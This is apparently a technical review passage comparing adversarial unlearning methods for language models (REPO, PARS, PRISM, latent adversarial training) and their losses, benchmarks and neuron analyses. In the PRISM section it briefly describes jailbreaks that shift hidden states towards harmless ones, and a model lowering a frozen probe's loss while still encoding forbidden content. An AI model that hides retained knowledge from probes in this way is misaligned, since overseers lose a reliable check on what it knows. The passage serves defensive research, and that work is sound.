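Let $s_r$ be a prompt followed by its benign continuation, and $s_f$ the same prompt followed by its toxic one. Let $h_t(s)$ be the hidden state for token $t$ of sequence $s$ after the last transformer layer. The discriminator, a network with 16 hidden units, turns $h_t$ into an estimate $q$ of the probability that the token came from a toxic sequence. Up to scaling for length and batch size, its loss is

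$$L_d = -\sum_{t}\log q\big(h_t(s_f)\big) - \sum_{t}\log\Big(1-q\big(h_t(s_r)\big)\Big).$$

Every token of the toxic sequence has the label 1, harmless words included.

The anchoring loss applies only to benign sequences:

$$L_a = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}_t(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the current model $\pi_\theta$ after token $t$ of $s_r$. The ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The anchoring loss compares the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, so it also penalises changes in how the model ranks the alternatives.

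REPO combines the two as

$$L = \alpha L_a + (1-\alpha) L_d,$$

with a gradient reversal layer between the model and the discriminator. The discriminator lowers $L_d$, while the layers that produce the hidden states lower $\alpha L_a - (1-\alpha)L_d$. By the same derivation as for SURE, a model that plays against the best possible discriminator minimises the anchoring loss plus a multiple of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between toxic and benign hidden states. Those two distributions pool tokens from all prompts and positions. No term compares the toxic continuation of a prompt with the benign continuation of the same prompt.

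The paper defines $\alpha$ inconsistently. In the training algorithm, $\alpha$ multiplies the anchoring loss, as above, but in the notes on hyperparameters it is the weight on the discriminator's loss. For both GPT-2 models $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the discriminator's loss has either four times the weight of the anchoring loss or a quarter of it, and anyone reimplementing REPO from the text would have to try both. For Gemma-2B $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the two losses have equal weight under either definition.

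### Which states move

The discriminator's loss is symmetric between toxic and benign states, so reversing its gradient pushes each set towards the other. The model could defeat the discriminator just as well by processing benign text as if it were toxic.

The anchoring loss penalizes moving benign states toward toxic ones. If a benign word's state moves to where the toxic states lie, the output head makes different predictions from it, and the divergence from the original model grows. Toxic states can move without this penalty because $L_a$ does not include the toxic continuations. Suppose the benign state starts at $-1$ and the toxic state at $1$, and that anchoring adds a penalty of $(h_r+1)^2$ on the benign state $h_r$. The discriminator fails wherever the two states coincide, but the penalty is zero only if they coincide at $-1$.

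Benign states do move somewhat. At the start of training, the current model is identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The discriminator's gradient therefore moves the benign states a little before the anchoring loss pulls them back. The anchoring loss also penalizes changes in the predictions rather than in the states, so benign states can change in any way that does not affect the output.

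Prompt tokens do not affect the adversarial training. Both sequences of a pair begin with the same prompt, and a hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the prompt's hidden states are identical in both. The discriminator therefore receives each of these vectors once with the label 1 and once with the label 0. If it assigns probability $q$ to the label 1, its loss on the two copies is $-\log q - \log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = \tfrac12$, where the gradient is zero. The same is true of any tokens the two continuations share before they diverge.

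This limits what REPO can train directly. The model uses the last shared state to predict the first word that differs between the two continuations. The discriminator doesn't push the model to change that prediction, and the anchoring loss penalises changing it. The adversarial loss acts only after the texts diverge, and it trains the model to process the rest of a toxic text as it would benign text. If the model also becomes less likely to start a toxic passage, that must come from generalisation, which is possible because the same weights produce the states at every position.

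### One training step

The published algorithm has six lines.

1. Join each prompt in the batch to its benign continuation and to its toxic continuation, which gives $s_r$ and $s_f$.
2. Run the current model and a frozen copy of the original on the benign sequences, and compute $L_a$.
3. Give the discriminator the hidden state of every token in both kinds of sequence, with label 0 for benign and 1 for toxic, and compute $L_d$.
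4. Update the discriminator with a gradient step that lowers $L_d$, using a learning rate of its own.
5. Update the language model with a gradient step on $\alpha L_a + (1-\alpha)L_d$.
6. The last line is only a comment: in line 5, the discriminator's gradient passes through the reversal layer before it reaches the model.

The discriminator takes one step for each step of the model. The algorithm does not specify whether line 5 recomputes $L_d$ with the discriminator's new weights. In the toy game of Mescheder and colleagues, this choice determined whether the model spiraled away from the equilibrium or circled it. Training lasted ten epochs for the GPT-2 models and five for Gemma-2B.

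### DPO and NPO on the same pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on preferences with a simple cross-entropy loss, without reinforcement learning. In the form that *Negative Preference Optimization* uses, with $x$ for the prompt, $y_r$ for the benign continuation and $y_f$ for the toxic one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}.$$

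For a single pair, its gradient is

$$-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)\big].$$

The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the same for every token. In a toxic sentence, DPO pushes down "the" with the same weight as the insult beside it. The factor starts at one half and shrinks as the model increasingly favours the benign text. NPO keeps only the toxic term, and the REPO experiments added an ordinary training loss on the benign continuations to it.

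Both methods directly lower the probability of toxic text, whereas REPO's loss does not contain that probability. REPO lowers toxicity only if matched hidden states lead to matched predictions, which Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues claim they do.

REPO acts on hidden states because DPO seems to leave a model's ability to produce toxic text intact. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every group of weights, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons that promote insults were still there, but DPO had shifted the hidden states just enough to activate them less. Multiplying the input weights of seven such neurons by ten raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as the original model's 0.453.

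### Toxicity before any attack

All REPO scores here are from the first version of the paper. A later version, retitled *REPO*, makes the same claims in its abstract but without numbers. Scores also vary slightly between tables in the first version. After REPO, GPT-2 small scores 0.096 on forget prompts and 0.21 on RealToxicityPrompts in the main comparison, but 0.102 and 0.191 in the ablations.

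The scores are averages from Perspective API, from 0 to 1. On forget prompts, the original GPT-2 small scored 0.282. REPO lowered this to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. On retain prompts, the original model scored 0.046. Since both members of a pair begin with the same Wikipedia sentence, the forget prompts presumably include part of the toxic continuation. If so, the test measures how the model continues toxic text, which REPO trains directly.

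RealToxicityPrompts is the harder test, as its prompts come from outside the training data. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used its "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts, chosen to draw out extremely toxic text. GPT-2 small went from 0.512 to 0.21 with REPO and to 0.24 with NPO, the next best method. The two larger models gave these scores:

| Model and prompts | Original | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | Circuit breakers |
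|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, forget prompts | 0.281 | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.215 | 0.120 |
| GPT-2 medium, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2B, forget prompts | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Gemma-2B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.439 | 0.356 | 0.412 |

REPO has the lowest score in every row, though often not by much. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead over DPO is 0.018 for GPT-2 medium and 0.029 for Gemma-2B, and the results table doesn't report the variation between runs. DPO already achieves most of the reduction that REPO does, so the case for REPO depends more on the tests in which an attacker tries to restore the toxicity.

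The large gap between REPO and NPO on Gemma-2B may be weak evidence about NPO as a method. NPO left the model more toxic on forget prompts than before unlearning (0.247 against 0.208), which suggests its settings were unsuitable. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues took the standard settings for DPO and NPO from the original papers, and NPO's learning rate on Gemma-2B was a tenth of REPO's.

They also trained GPT-2 small with two simpler objectives. Ordinary training on the benign continuations, without a discriminator, lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score from 0.512 to 0.445. A SURE-style objective lowered it to 0.375, and REPO lowered it to 0.191. The discriminator therefore contributes more than plain training on clean text. The reason REPO did so much better than the SURE-style objective is less clear, because SURE's original design differs from REPO in both the retain loss and the comparison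 set.

### A single automatic scorer

REPO's toxicity results depend entirely on Perspective API, which is run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warned against comparing scores from different studies, because Jigsaw keeps retraining the underlying model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark also changed.

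Lee and colleagues reported a score of 0.453 for the original GPT-2 medium on the challenge prompts, while Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reported 0.513 with the same scorer. The difference of 0.06 is about three times REPO's lead over DPO on that model. Retraining may not be the cause, since the earlier rescoring mostly made prompts look less toxic. The two teams may have generated text with different settings. Comparisons within one paper are safer if the team scored all methods at about the same time and in the same way.

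Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues defend their use of a single scorer, Perspective, by pointing out that REPO does not optimise against it. This is true of the loss, but the training data are less independent. The probe that steered the toxic continuations was trained on comments that Jigsaw published for a public competition, and Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity datasets often follow the same annotation scheme as the data behind Perspective. The training text and the test may therefore share a definition of toxicity, including its errors. For instance, Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of text about gay and transgender people, so a model could lower its score by avoiding such language. Human ratings would have helped to check whether this happened.

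Jigsaw will end the Perspective service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after that. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from existing datasets, but new output from an unlearned model would need a different scorer.

### Where the hidden states change

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues measured how REPO changes a model's hidden states. They ran the original and unlearned models on the same toxic continuation and computed one minus the cosine similarity of the two hidden states at each layer and token. They call this quantity drift and plot it as a map of layers against tokens.

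REPO's map shows strong drift in the later layers, almost all of it at the toxic words. DPO and NPO produce weaker drift, spread over more tokens and layers. Like REPO, circuit breakers and RMU act on hidden states and mainly change the later layers, but circuit breakers change whole layers at once, and RMU's changes are scattered over many tokens.

An ablation links this concentration to the discriminator's input. The variant split each text into non-overlapping segments and gave the discriminator the average hidden state of each segment. The drift then spread across many tokens, as one would expect when every state in a segment receives the same gradient. Unlearning also became less effective for a given loss of language ability. This is the best evidence for the token-level design, since only the discriminator's input changed. The maps show single examples, so they illustrate the pattern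 but don't measure how regular it is.

The same localisation is some evidence against the worry about writing style. If the discriminator had mainly learned to distinguish greedy text from PPLM text, changes would probably appear throughout the toxic continuation, because style affects every word.

### Neurons and weights

The neuron analysis builds on the work of Lee and colleagues. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, whose output they write as

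$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(h \cdot k_i).$$

Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Its activation $m_i$ is a nonlinear function $\phi$ of the dot product of the hidden state and $k_i$, and the neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues looked for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as $W_{\text{toxic}}$ and found that many of them raise the probability of swear words and insults. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 4,096 such neurons.

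Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning in three sets of 2,000 neurons: those most aligned with $W_{\text{toxic}}$, those most opposed to it, and a random selection of the rest. REPO, DPO and NPO all produced their largest changes in the first two sets and only small changes in the random set. REPO changed the neurons most aligned with $W_{\text{toxic}}$ considerably more than DPO or NPO did.

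The abstract describes REPO's edits to neurons that encode toxicity as deep and localised, which fits the neurons' activations better than their weights. Under all three methods, the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons kept a cosine similarity close to 1 to their original values, and REPO changed them only slightly more than the other two did. The neurons respond differently mainly because they receive different hidden states. Lee and colleagues had found much the same for DPO.

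By another measure, REPO does change the weights more. The relative distance between the original and unlearned weights was substantially larger for REPO than for DPO or NPO, especially from the middle layers to the last. The two findings are compatible because cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.99)} \approx 0.14$$

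of that length. The extra change may also lie in the attention layers or in other neurons.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's larger weight changes to the adversarial loss on the last layer's hidden states, but its higher learning rate could also explain them. On GPT-2 medium, REPO's learning rate was five times that of DPO and NPO over the same number of epochs, and DPO and NPO also had capped gradients. A comparison at equal learning rates, or at equal toxicity, would distinguish between the two explanations.

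### Whether the toxic neurons explain the effect

A large change in toxic neurons does not show that those neurons cause the drop in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this for DPO in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using the same 24,576 pairs. They ran the original model but set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If these neurons accounted for DPO's effect, the patched model should have become about as benign as the DPO model. The patch produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

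Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, with a small net reduction in each layer. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, two aligned with the toxic direction and two opposed to it. Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models.

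REPO might differ from DPO here, because it changes the most toxic neurons more. But the REPO paper contains no such patching experiment, and its measurements show only where activations changed. REPO also strongly changes neurons opposed to toxicity, which fits Yang and colleagues' account that suppressing a few toxic neurons is only a minor part of the mechanism.

### Three small base models and one behaviour

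The experiments cover GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B, all base models that were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The team updated all the weights of the GPT-2 models. For Gemma-2B, the largest model, they used LoRA, a more restricted form of training that updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models to limit the compute needed to analyze layers and neurons. They expect REPO to scale easily because it needs only access to hidden states and a small discriminator. Limiting compute is a weak reason to stop at 2 billion parameters, since Yang and colleagues studied neurons in models with 7 and 8 billion. An instruction-tuned model would also be a different kind of test, because it may already have separate internal states for requests that it refuses.

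They suggest that REPO could also remove memorised data or dangerous skills, but they tested it only on toxicity. Toxicity suits a token-level discriminator unusually well because single words often carry it. In instructions for making a weapon, each word may be harmless and the danger may lie in how the steps fit together. The discriminator could still detect this, since a hidden state also reflects the preceding text, but the label would apply to hundreds of ordinary tokens and the changes might not stay as localised. A benign counterpart is also harder to define. A toxic continuation can be paired with a polite one on the same subject, but a dangerous procedure could be paired with a refusal, a vague answer or a wrong one, and each would give the hidden states a different target.

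## Other adversaries: decoders trained on hidden states, and frozen probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS, which does not need a benign counterpart to the forget text. PARS uses a decoder instead of the discriminator that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used in REPO. The decoder learns to predict the forget text from the model's hidden states, outputting a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while the model learns to make those predictions worse.

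A decoder is a better adversary for removing facts, because hidden states can still encode an answer even when a discriminator can't tell forgetText states from retain-text states. Suppose a hidden state is a single number, and two forget questions with the answers 2004 and 2005 produce the states $-1$ and $1$. If retain text produces $-1$ and $1$ equally often, the two distributions match, so no discriminator can beat chance, but a decoder can still recover the right year from each forget state. Conversely, if every forget token produced the state 5, a decoder would learn nothing from it, but a discriminator could identify every forget token.

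### The decoder's loss

PARS trains one decoder at each layer in a chosen set $\Lambda$. The loss of the decoder at layer $\ell$, with weights $\phi^{(\ell)}$, is

$$L_p^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\!\left(x_t \mid h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\right)\right],$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state just before token $x_t$. This is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, except that the decoder replaces all the layers above $\ell$. It averages over every token in the text, so "the" and "of" count as much as a name or a date.

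For fixed model weights $\theta$, the best decoders are

$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{\ell\in\Lambda} L_p^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi).$$

The model is then trained against them:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\ell\in\Lambda} L_p^{(\ell)}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on retain text, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the NPO loss. The minus sign has the same effect as a gradient reversal layer.

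The best decoders depend on $\theta$, but the exact gradient for the model is the same as if they were fixed, because at the optimum a small change in a decoder's weights has no first-order effect on its loss. This no longer holds exactly if the decoders have not finished training.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used these settings, with six epochs and updates to all the model's weights:

| Benchmark | Model | Layers with a decoder | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
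|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 6 | 0.5 |
| MUSE, news | LLaMA2-7B | 24, 26, 28, 30 | 4 | 0.75 |

For the question about Paul O'Grady's stag party, the decoder at layer 28 produced the right year before PARS and "2 Silicon Valley techies" after it. This is an easy test for PARS because layer 28 is one of the four layers it trains against.

### How far the loss can rise

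Matching is complete when forget and retain states have the same distribution. PARS has no target distribution for forget states, and its objective improves whenever the decoders' loss rises.

With the best possible decoder, that rise has a ceiling. A decoder can always ignore the hidden state and predict each token according to how often it occurs in the forget text. If the decoder can represent any function of the hidden state, its lowest loss is

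$$\min_\phi L_p = H(x_t \mid h) = H(x_t) - I(x_t; h),$$

where $H(x_t)$ is the entropy of the token frequencies and $I(x_t;h)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the hidden state reveals about the next token. At the ceiling, the mutual information is zero. In the example with two years, the ceiling is $\log 2$, or 0.693. A linear decoder can reach its ceiling earlier, while a more powerful decoder could still recover the answer.

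Even this ceiling is too high a goal for a model meant to resemble a retrained one, because a decoder trained on a retrained model's hidden states would do far better than token frequencies. Nothing in the PARS objective stops the model at that point.

If the decoder lags behind the model, the decoder's loss has no ceiling, and the model can gain by swapping states, as it can against an outdated discriminator. For example, if the decoder gives the correct year a probability of 99%, swapping the two states raises its loss from 0.01 to 4.6 without removing any information. Reisizadeh and colleagues define the objective with fully trained decoders but don't specify how often the decoders are updated, so it is unclear how closely training follows the definition.

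The decoder term also lacks the main safeguard of NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the forget text becomes improbable. When the decoder gives the correct token a probability $p$, the gradient of its loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1-p$, so the push is strongest when the decoder has already failed. Only the retain loss clearly opposes this push, and only where changing forget states also harms predictions on retain text.

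One result on TOFU suggests that PARS overshoots. Min-K%++, a membership inference test, measures how many standard deviations each token's log-probability lies from the average over the vocabulary, then averages the lowest 40% of these scores. On the forget set, the original model scored $-1.8$ and four comparison methods scored between $-3.1$ and $-6.3$, but PARS scored $-104.6$. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, because a high score suggests that the model trained on the text. But a model that had never seen the text would hardly score this low, so an attacker could identify the forget set by looking for such extreme scores. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, call this kind of leak over-unlearning. The TOFU comparison has no score for a retrained model, so it doesn't show how large the overshoot is.

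The forget set in the TOFU experiments has only 400 question-answer pairs, and the objective trains and scores the decoders on the same text. A large decoder could also memorise some of the answers, and its loss would then be low even if the model retained no knowledge of them. The probing study used held-out questions to guard against this, but the training objective does not.

### Memory and time

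With four decoders, PARS needs about 50% more GPU memory than NPO on TOFU and 15% more on MUSE's news articles. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute this to storing intermediate hidden states and gradients. The size of the decoders may explain why the overhead is larger on TOFU, where the model is smaller. If the decoders are linear maps from a hidden state to the vocabulary, as in the probing study, the four for LLaMA-3.2-1B have about 1.05 billion weights, almost as many as the model. The four for LLaMA2-7B, which has a smaller vocabulary, have about 0.5 billion.

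The paper is inconsistent about training time. According to its text, PARS raised the time from one hour to three on TOFU and from two hours to four on MUSE, but the table of costs swaps the figures for the two benchmarks. Either way, PARS adds two hours on each benchmark.

### PRISM and its frozen probe

Yan and colleagues avoid most of this work with PRISM, which trains a probe before unlearning and then freezes it. They run the original model on forget and retain texts and average each text's hidden states at one layer. The probe, a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, learns to tell from this average whether a text is from the forget or retain set. They use layer 28 for WMDP, layer 24 for MUSE's news articles and layer 32, the last, for MUSE's books.

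The probe also trains on slightly altered states. If $z$ is an averaged hidden state and $g$ is the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to $z$, the altered state is

$$z_{\text{adv}} = z + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

Each coordinate moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, this is the worst change possible within that limit. The loss on the altered states has a weight of 0.4 relative to the loss on the originals.

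After training, the probe's weights stay fixed, and the model learns to make the probe classify forget text as harmless:

$$L_{\text{probe}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\log p(\text{harmless} \mid z_\theta(x))\big].$$

This is the loss with inverted labels that Tzeng and colleagues studied, but with a frozen discriminator. PRISM adds it to an NPO loss with a small weight, 0.05 in most experiments. PRISM also applies two techniques to the model's weights. Sharpness-aware minimization computes the forget gradient after a small step in the direction that most increases the forget loss, which is meant to make relearning harder. Gradient projection removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient.

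### Lowering a probe's loss without matching

A frozen probe has a fixed boundary, and its loss is low for any hidden state far enough on the harmless side. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, with forget text at $(1, 1)$ and retain text at $(-1, -1)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate, $p(\text{harmless}) = \sigma(-2h_1)$. Moving the forget state to $(-1, 1)$ lowers the probe's loss to 0.13, and moving it to $(-3, 1)$ lowers it to 0.002. Neither position matches the retain state, and the one with the lower loss is further from it. A discriminator that kept learning would start to use the second coordinate, and its gradient would then push the model to remove the difference there too.

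Refitting the probe periodically doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, against a linear probe refitted every 25 steps. The probe distinguished text the model had memorised, such as the MIT software licence, from paraphrases of it. The model learned to make the hidden states of each pair equal along the probe's direction. A new probe trained on the last layer then misclassified every held-out text. Reversing that probe's answers would classify every text correctly, so its zero accuracy doesn't show that the distinction was erased.

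The degree of separation is uncertain. A second scoring protocol in the same paper gave an accuracy of 0.857 instead of 1 after correcting for reversed answers. Even shuffled labels can score highly under this correction. In about one shuffle in twenty, the best result over five depths reached 0.929. Still, if the hidden states matched, a probe should be right about half the time, so an accuracy below chance is not evidence of matching.

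Reisizadeh and colleagues object that PRISM aligns hidden states with a decision boundary without identifying the sensitive information in them. The experiment on books is open to this objection because its forget set contains the Harry Potter novels and its retain set contains articles from a fan wiki, which a probe could separate by style alone. A model could then lower the probe's loss by processing the novels more like encyclopedia articles while still encoding the plot.

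### What the altered states are for

Yan and colleagues train their probe on altered hidden states to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They build on earlier work, which found that successful jailbreaks shift the hidden states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. A tiny shift could change the output of a probe whose boundary lies very close to its training examples. Training on the worst small shifts moves the boundary away from the examples. The model must then move forget states further to lower the probe's loss, and Yan and colleagues expect that an attacker will have to move them further too.

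The first half of this argument is plausible, because without the altered states the model might learn a tiny change that flips the probe's classification but leaves the content intact. The second half is less convincing, because PRISM also moves forget states towards the harmless side, where a jailbreak is supposed to move them. Whether the model then gives a harmless answer depends on the NPO loss and on how the later layers process the state.

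To show that PRISM widens the margin, Yan and colleagues measured the distance from 100 forget examples to the probe's boundary. The median rose from 0.682 in the original model to 0.852 after PRISM. They describe the distance as signed, with positive values on the harmless side. If so, the probe misclassified most forget examples as harmless even before unlearning. If the distance is unsigned, a larger value doesn't show which side the examples are on. In either case, the distance is measured with the same probe that PRISM trains against, so it can't detect differences that this probe misses.

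### What the probe contributes

An ablation on MUSE's books removed the probe and the gradient projection, separately and together. Before relearning, every version scored zero on reproducing the books and answering questions about them, so the probe isn't necessary for apparent forgetting. The versions differed in their knowledge of the retain set and in their scores after 100 steps of relearning.

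| Version of PRISM | Retain knowledge before relearning (higher is better) | Verbatim recall after relearning (lower is better) | Forget knowledge after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| Without the probe | 36.5 | 11.1 | 41.0 |
| Without gradient projection | 32.6 | 15.7 | 29.1 |
| Without either | 30.5 | 17.7 | 32.6 |

The probe's largest effect is on retain knowledge, which is surprising because its loss applies only to forget text. Perhaps the loss moves forget states to a region that the later layers already handle well, so that NPO disrupts the model less. The probe adds 13 points of retain knowledge with the gradient projection, but only 2 without it.

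Retain knowledge was higher with a probe at all twelve layers tested, at 41.5 or more compared with 36.5 without one. The effect on relearning is less reliable. Verbatim recall after relearning was higher with a probe than without one at five of the twelve layers, and it varied sharply between nearby layers, from 20.1 at layer 21 to 6.7 at layer 23. Yan and colleagues chose layer 32, which had the best retain knowledge and nearly the lowest verbatim recall, so the results for the complete method are among the most favourable of the twelve.

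On the news articles, the weight of the probe's loss made little difference to relearning. Yan and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.075 to 0.25. After 100 steps of relearning, verbatim recall was between 54.5 and 58.7, about the same as the 58.3 before unlearning. They conclude that larger weights make the model more robust, but the largest weight had the highest verbatim recall.

These ablations vary or remove the probe's loss as a whole. They don't compare PRISM's probe with one trained only on unaltered states, or with one that keeps training during unlearning, so they don't show whether the altered states help or whether freezing the probe does harm. Freezing does keep the probe's added time low, at 4.8% per step. Most of PRISM's extra time comes from sharpness-aware minimization.

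### Adversaries that perturb hidden states

In latent adversarial training, the adversary perturbs hidden states rather than classifying or decoding them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a vector of limited length to the hidden states, usually at four evenly spaced layers. They choose the vector by gradient descent so that the model produces the unwanted text, and then train the model to behave well despite it. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) applies the same idea to unlearning, with a perturbation at a single layer. The AGT-AO method of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), described in *AGTAO*, perturbs layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model and refines the perturbation in four steps. Because early attacks made training unstable, the method omits the perturbation during the first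 epoch and later applies it only when the gradient has shrunk to less than 60% of its size at the end of that epoch. In all these methods, a perturbation may supply the information that the model is supposed to forget, and the later layers learn not to express it. This can make unlearning harder to undo, but it doesn't require the unperturbed states to lose the information or to resemble states on retain text.

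| Method | What the adversary produces | Whether it keeps learning | Layers | Target for forget states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | Probability that a token came from toxic text | Yes, one step per model step | Last | States on benign continuations |
| PARS | Prediction of the next forget token | Yes, to its optimum by definition | Four | None; any state that is hard to decode |
| PRISM | Probability that a text's average state came from forget text | No | One | The harmless side of a fixed boundary |
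| Probe-geometry alignment | A direction separating memorised text from paraphrases | Refitted every 25 steps | Several | Same position as the paraphrase along that direction |
| Latent adversarial training | A perturbation that brings out unwanted text | No lasting weights; a new search each time | Usually four | None from the adversary |
| AGT-AO | A perturbation that raises the unlearning loss | No lasting weights; four steps per search | One | None |

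## Whether matching hidden states makes output distributions match

REPO relies on the output head to turn matched hidden states into matched predictions. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues justify this with what they call an informal argument. The logits are $z_t = Wh_t + b$, so if the hidden states along the toxic continuation of a given prompt match those along the benign one, the logits and next-token probabilities match too. The model then can't reliably continue a toxic text "beyond what the benign trajectory would produce".

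This argument applies when the states for the same prompt are equal. Training against a discriminator only makes states pooled from all prompts hard to tell apart. The REPO paper doesn't examine this difference, so readers have to deduce its consequences from the published loss functions.

### Equal and nearly equal states

If toxic and benign text have exactly equal hidden states in the last layer, their output distributions also match. The same head processes both, so equal states give equal logits whatever $W$ and $b$ are, even if training has changed them. GPT-2 also normalises the state before the head, but in the same way for both texts.

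However, hidden states probably never match exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost surely gives different texts different states at their last token. Two texts can share a state only if the weights are in a set of measure zero. Random initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and a finite number of gradient descent steps doesn't move them into it. The proof covers ordinary training with smooth components but doesn't cover training against a discriminator.

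They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. In the last layer, the closest pair was 0.62 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.27 apart in Mistral-7B. Nobody had trained these models to bring states together, so the distances after REPO could be much smaller.

If the theorem also holds for adversarial training, a finite set of toxic texts and a finite set of benign texts would have no hidden states in common once the texts diverge. A discriminator of unlimited capacity could then separate the two sets of states perfectly, so "matching" could only mean that a discriminator of limited capacity fails to separate them.

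What matters in practice is how much the output changes when two states are close. Let $\eta$ be the vector of differences between their logits. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z+\eta)\big) \le \tfrac12 \max_i |\eta_i|^2.$$

The proof follows the probabilities as the logits move in a straight line from $z$ to $z+\eta$. The divergence equals

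$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_t(\eta_i)\,dt,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the logit changes when tokens have the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(z+t\eta)$. If no logit changes by more than $c$, all the changes lie between $-c$ and $c$, so their variance is at most $c^2$. The integral of $1-t$ supplies the factor of one half.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input under every $p$-norm. A related bound for single tokens follows, since no token's probability can change by more than half the largest logit change. The table applies both bounds and adds an example in which two tokens start equally likely, then one logit rises by the stated amount and the other falls by the same amount.

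| Largest logit change | Limit on the KL divergence | Limit on the change in any probability | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 nats | 0.1 | 0.0199 nats; one token goes from 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 nats | 1, which is no limit | 1.33 nats; one token goes from 0.50 to 0.98 |

A logit change of 0.2 has little effect, while a change of 2 can turn an even choice into near certainty.

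The distance between two states doesn't determine the logit change by itself. If $w_i$ is the head's row for token $i$, and $\Delta h$ the difference between the states, then

$$|\eta_i| = |w_i\cdot\Delta h| \le \|w_i\|\,\|\Delta h\|.$$

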